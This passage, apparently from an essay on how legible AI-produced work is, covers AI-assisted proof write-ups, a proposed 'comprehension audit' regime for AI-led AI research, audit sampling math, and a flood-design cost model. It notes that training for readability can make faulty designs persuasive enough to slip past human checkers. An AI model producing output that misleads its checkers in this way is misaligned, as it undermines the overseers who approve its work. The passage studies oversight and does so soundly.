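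This hasn't yet worked for the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from several AI systems, wrote a guide whose second version is 265 pages long, but one central step still depends on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that others have written two complete accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has yet reviewed either account in full. The certificate covers only the Lean code, so an error in one of these accounts could give readers a clear but mistaken idea of why the theorem holds.

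### Auditing what people understand

A developer can also test whether the people who approve an output understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for companies that use AI to build AI, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They point out that Anthropic classed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads". A person supervises and approves the outputs of such work, but the definition doesn't require her to understand them. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

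In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, much as in an oral examination. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Between them, they must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and the process they followed, and that they know the findings and their analysis well. Auditors assess what contributors understood when they approved the work, so cramming for the audit shouldn't help.

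The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling the gaps. After a failure, the contributors must stop developing the work, and the company must stop releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team understands it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues don't want audit results to affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear punishment will hide what they don't know.

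Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a share $f$ of all contributions would fail, and failures are independent, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 25% of changes would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous change that nobody understood.

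Work can pass an audit and still be wrong, because people can understand a design thoroughly and miss its flaw. The proposal also doesn't require contributors to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry already knows. This exemption is reasonable, since every team would otherwise fail, but it covers the part of the work that people understand least. For an approval-based definition, the audit amounts to a stricter C, which counts a person's approval only if she can explain what she approved.

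### When the demand is worth its price

Suppose 90% of a system's unreadable flood-control designs work, and engineers have to accept them without checking. If the city insists on readable designs, only 80% work, but the engineers catch nine out of ten faulty ones and reject none of the good ones. With $b$ again the gain from a good design and $L$ the loss from a bad one, the average values are

$$\text{unreadable: } 0.9\,b - 0.1\,L, \qquad \text{readable: } 0.8\,b - 0.02\,L.$$

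Readable designs are better if $L > 1.25\,b$. With $b = 1$ and $L = 9$, readable designs are worth 0.62 each and unreadable ones are worth 0, so the city should accept the legibility tax as long as checking costs less than 0.62 per design. With $L = 1$, unreadable designs are slightly better even if checking is free. But if training for readability has made faulty designs so persuasive that the engineers catch only one in ten of them, readable designs are worth −0.82 each when $L = 9$, and the city would do better with unreadable ones. It would do better still to test, before adopting the policy, how many planted faults its engineers catch.

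Checking can take a lot of time. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A referee who spent two days on each paper would need about six working years to read them all.

Competition makes it harder to take that time. OpenAI began its attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it announced its result a week later. NPR reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem, felt forced to publish his preliminary results before he was happy with the write-up. OpenAI has since set up a group of mathematicians to advise on reviewing and sharing results, but the group has no say over how fast the company pursues them. A company that paused work after every failed comprehension audit would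 fall behind rivals that didn't, unless regulators or an agreement required them all to pause.

Some outputs have no short version. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, another program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every text up to that limit, which Turing's 1936 work rules out. So whatever method a program uses to calculate a limit, some provable statements have only proofs that exceed it. A rule that people must be able to read every proof would permanently exclude theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to read. Similarly, a flood forecast that depends on 400 small effects has no faithful explanation in three sentences.

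For the long proof, the certificate already rules out nearly all errors, so a readable version mainly helps people who want to know why the theorem is true. They can wait for it while others use the result. For the thirty-year coastal plan, legibility is very useful now. Residents who can follow the plan may discover that it assumes half a metre of sea-level rise, or that it gives up their street, and they can object before construction begins. They still won't know which storms will come. The claim that a sailor sang before he drowned in 1740 is completely legible, but nobody can check it.
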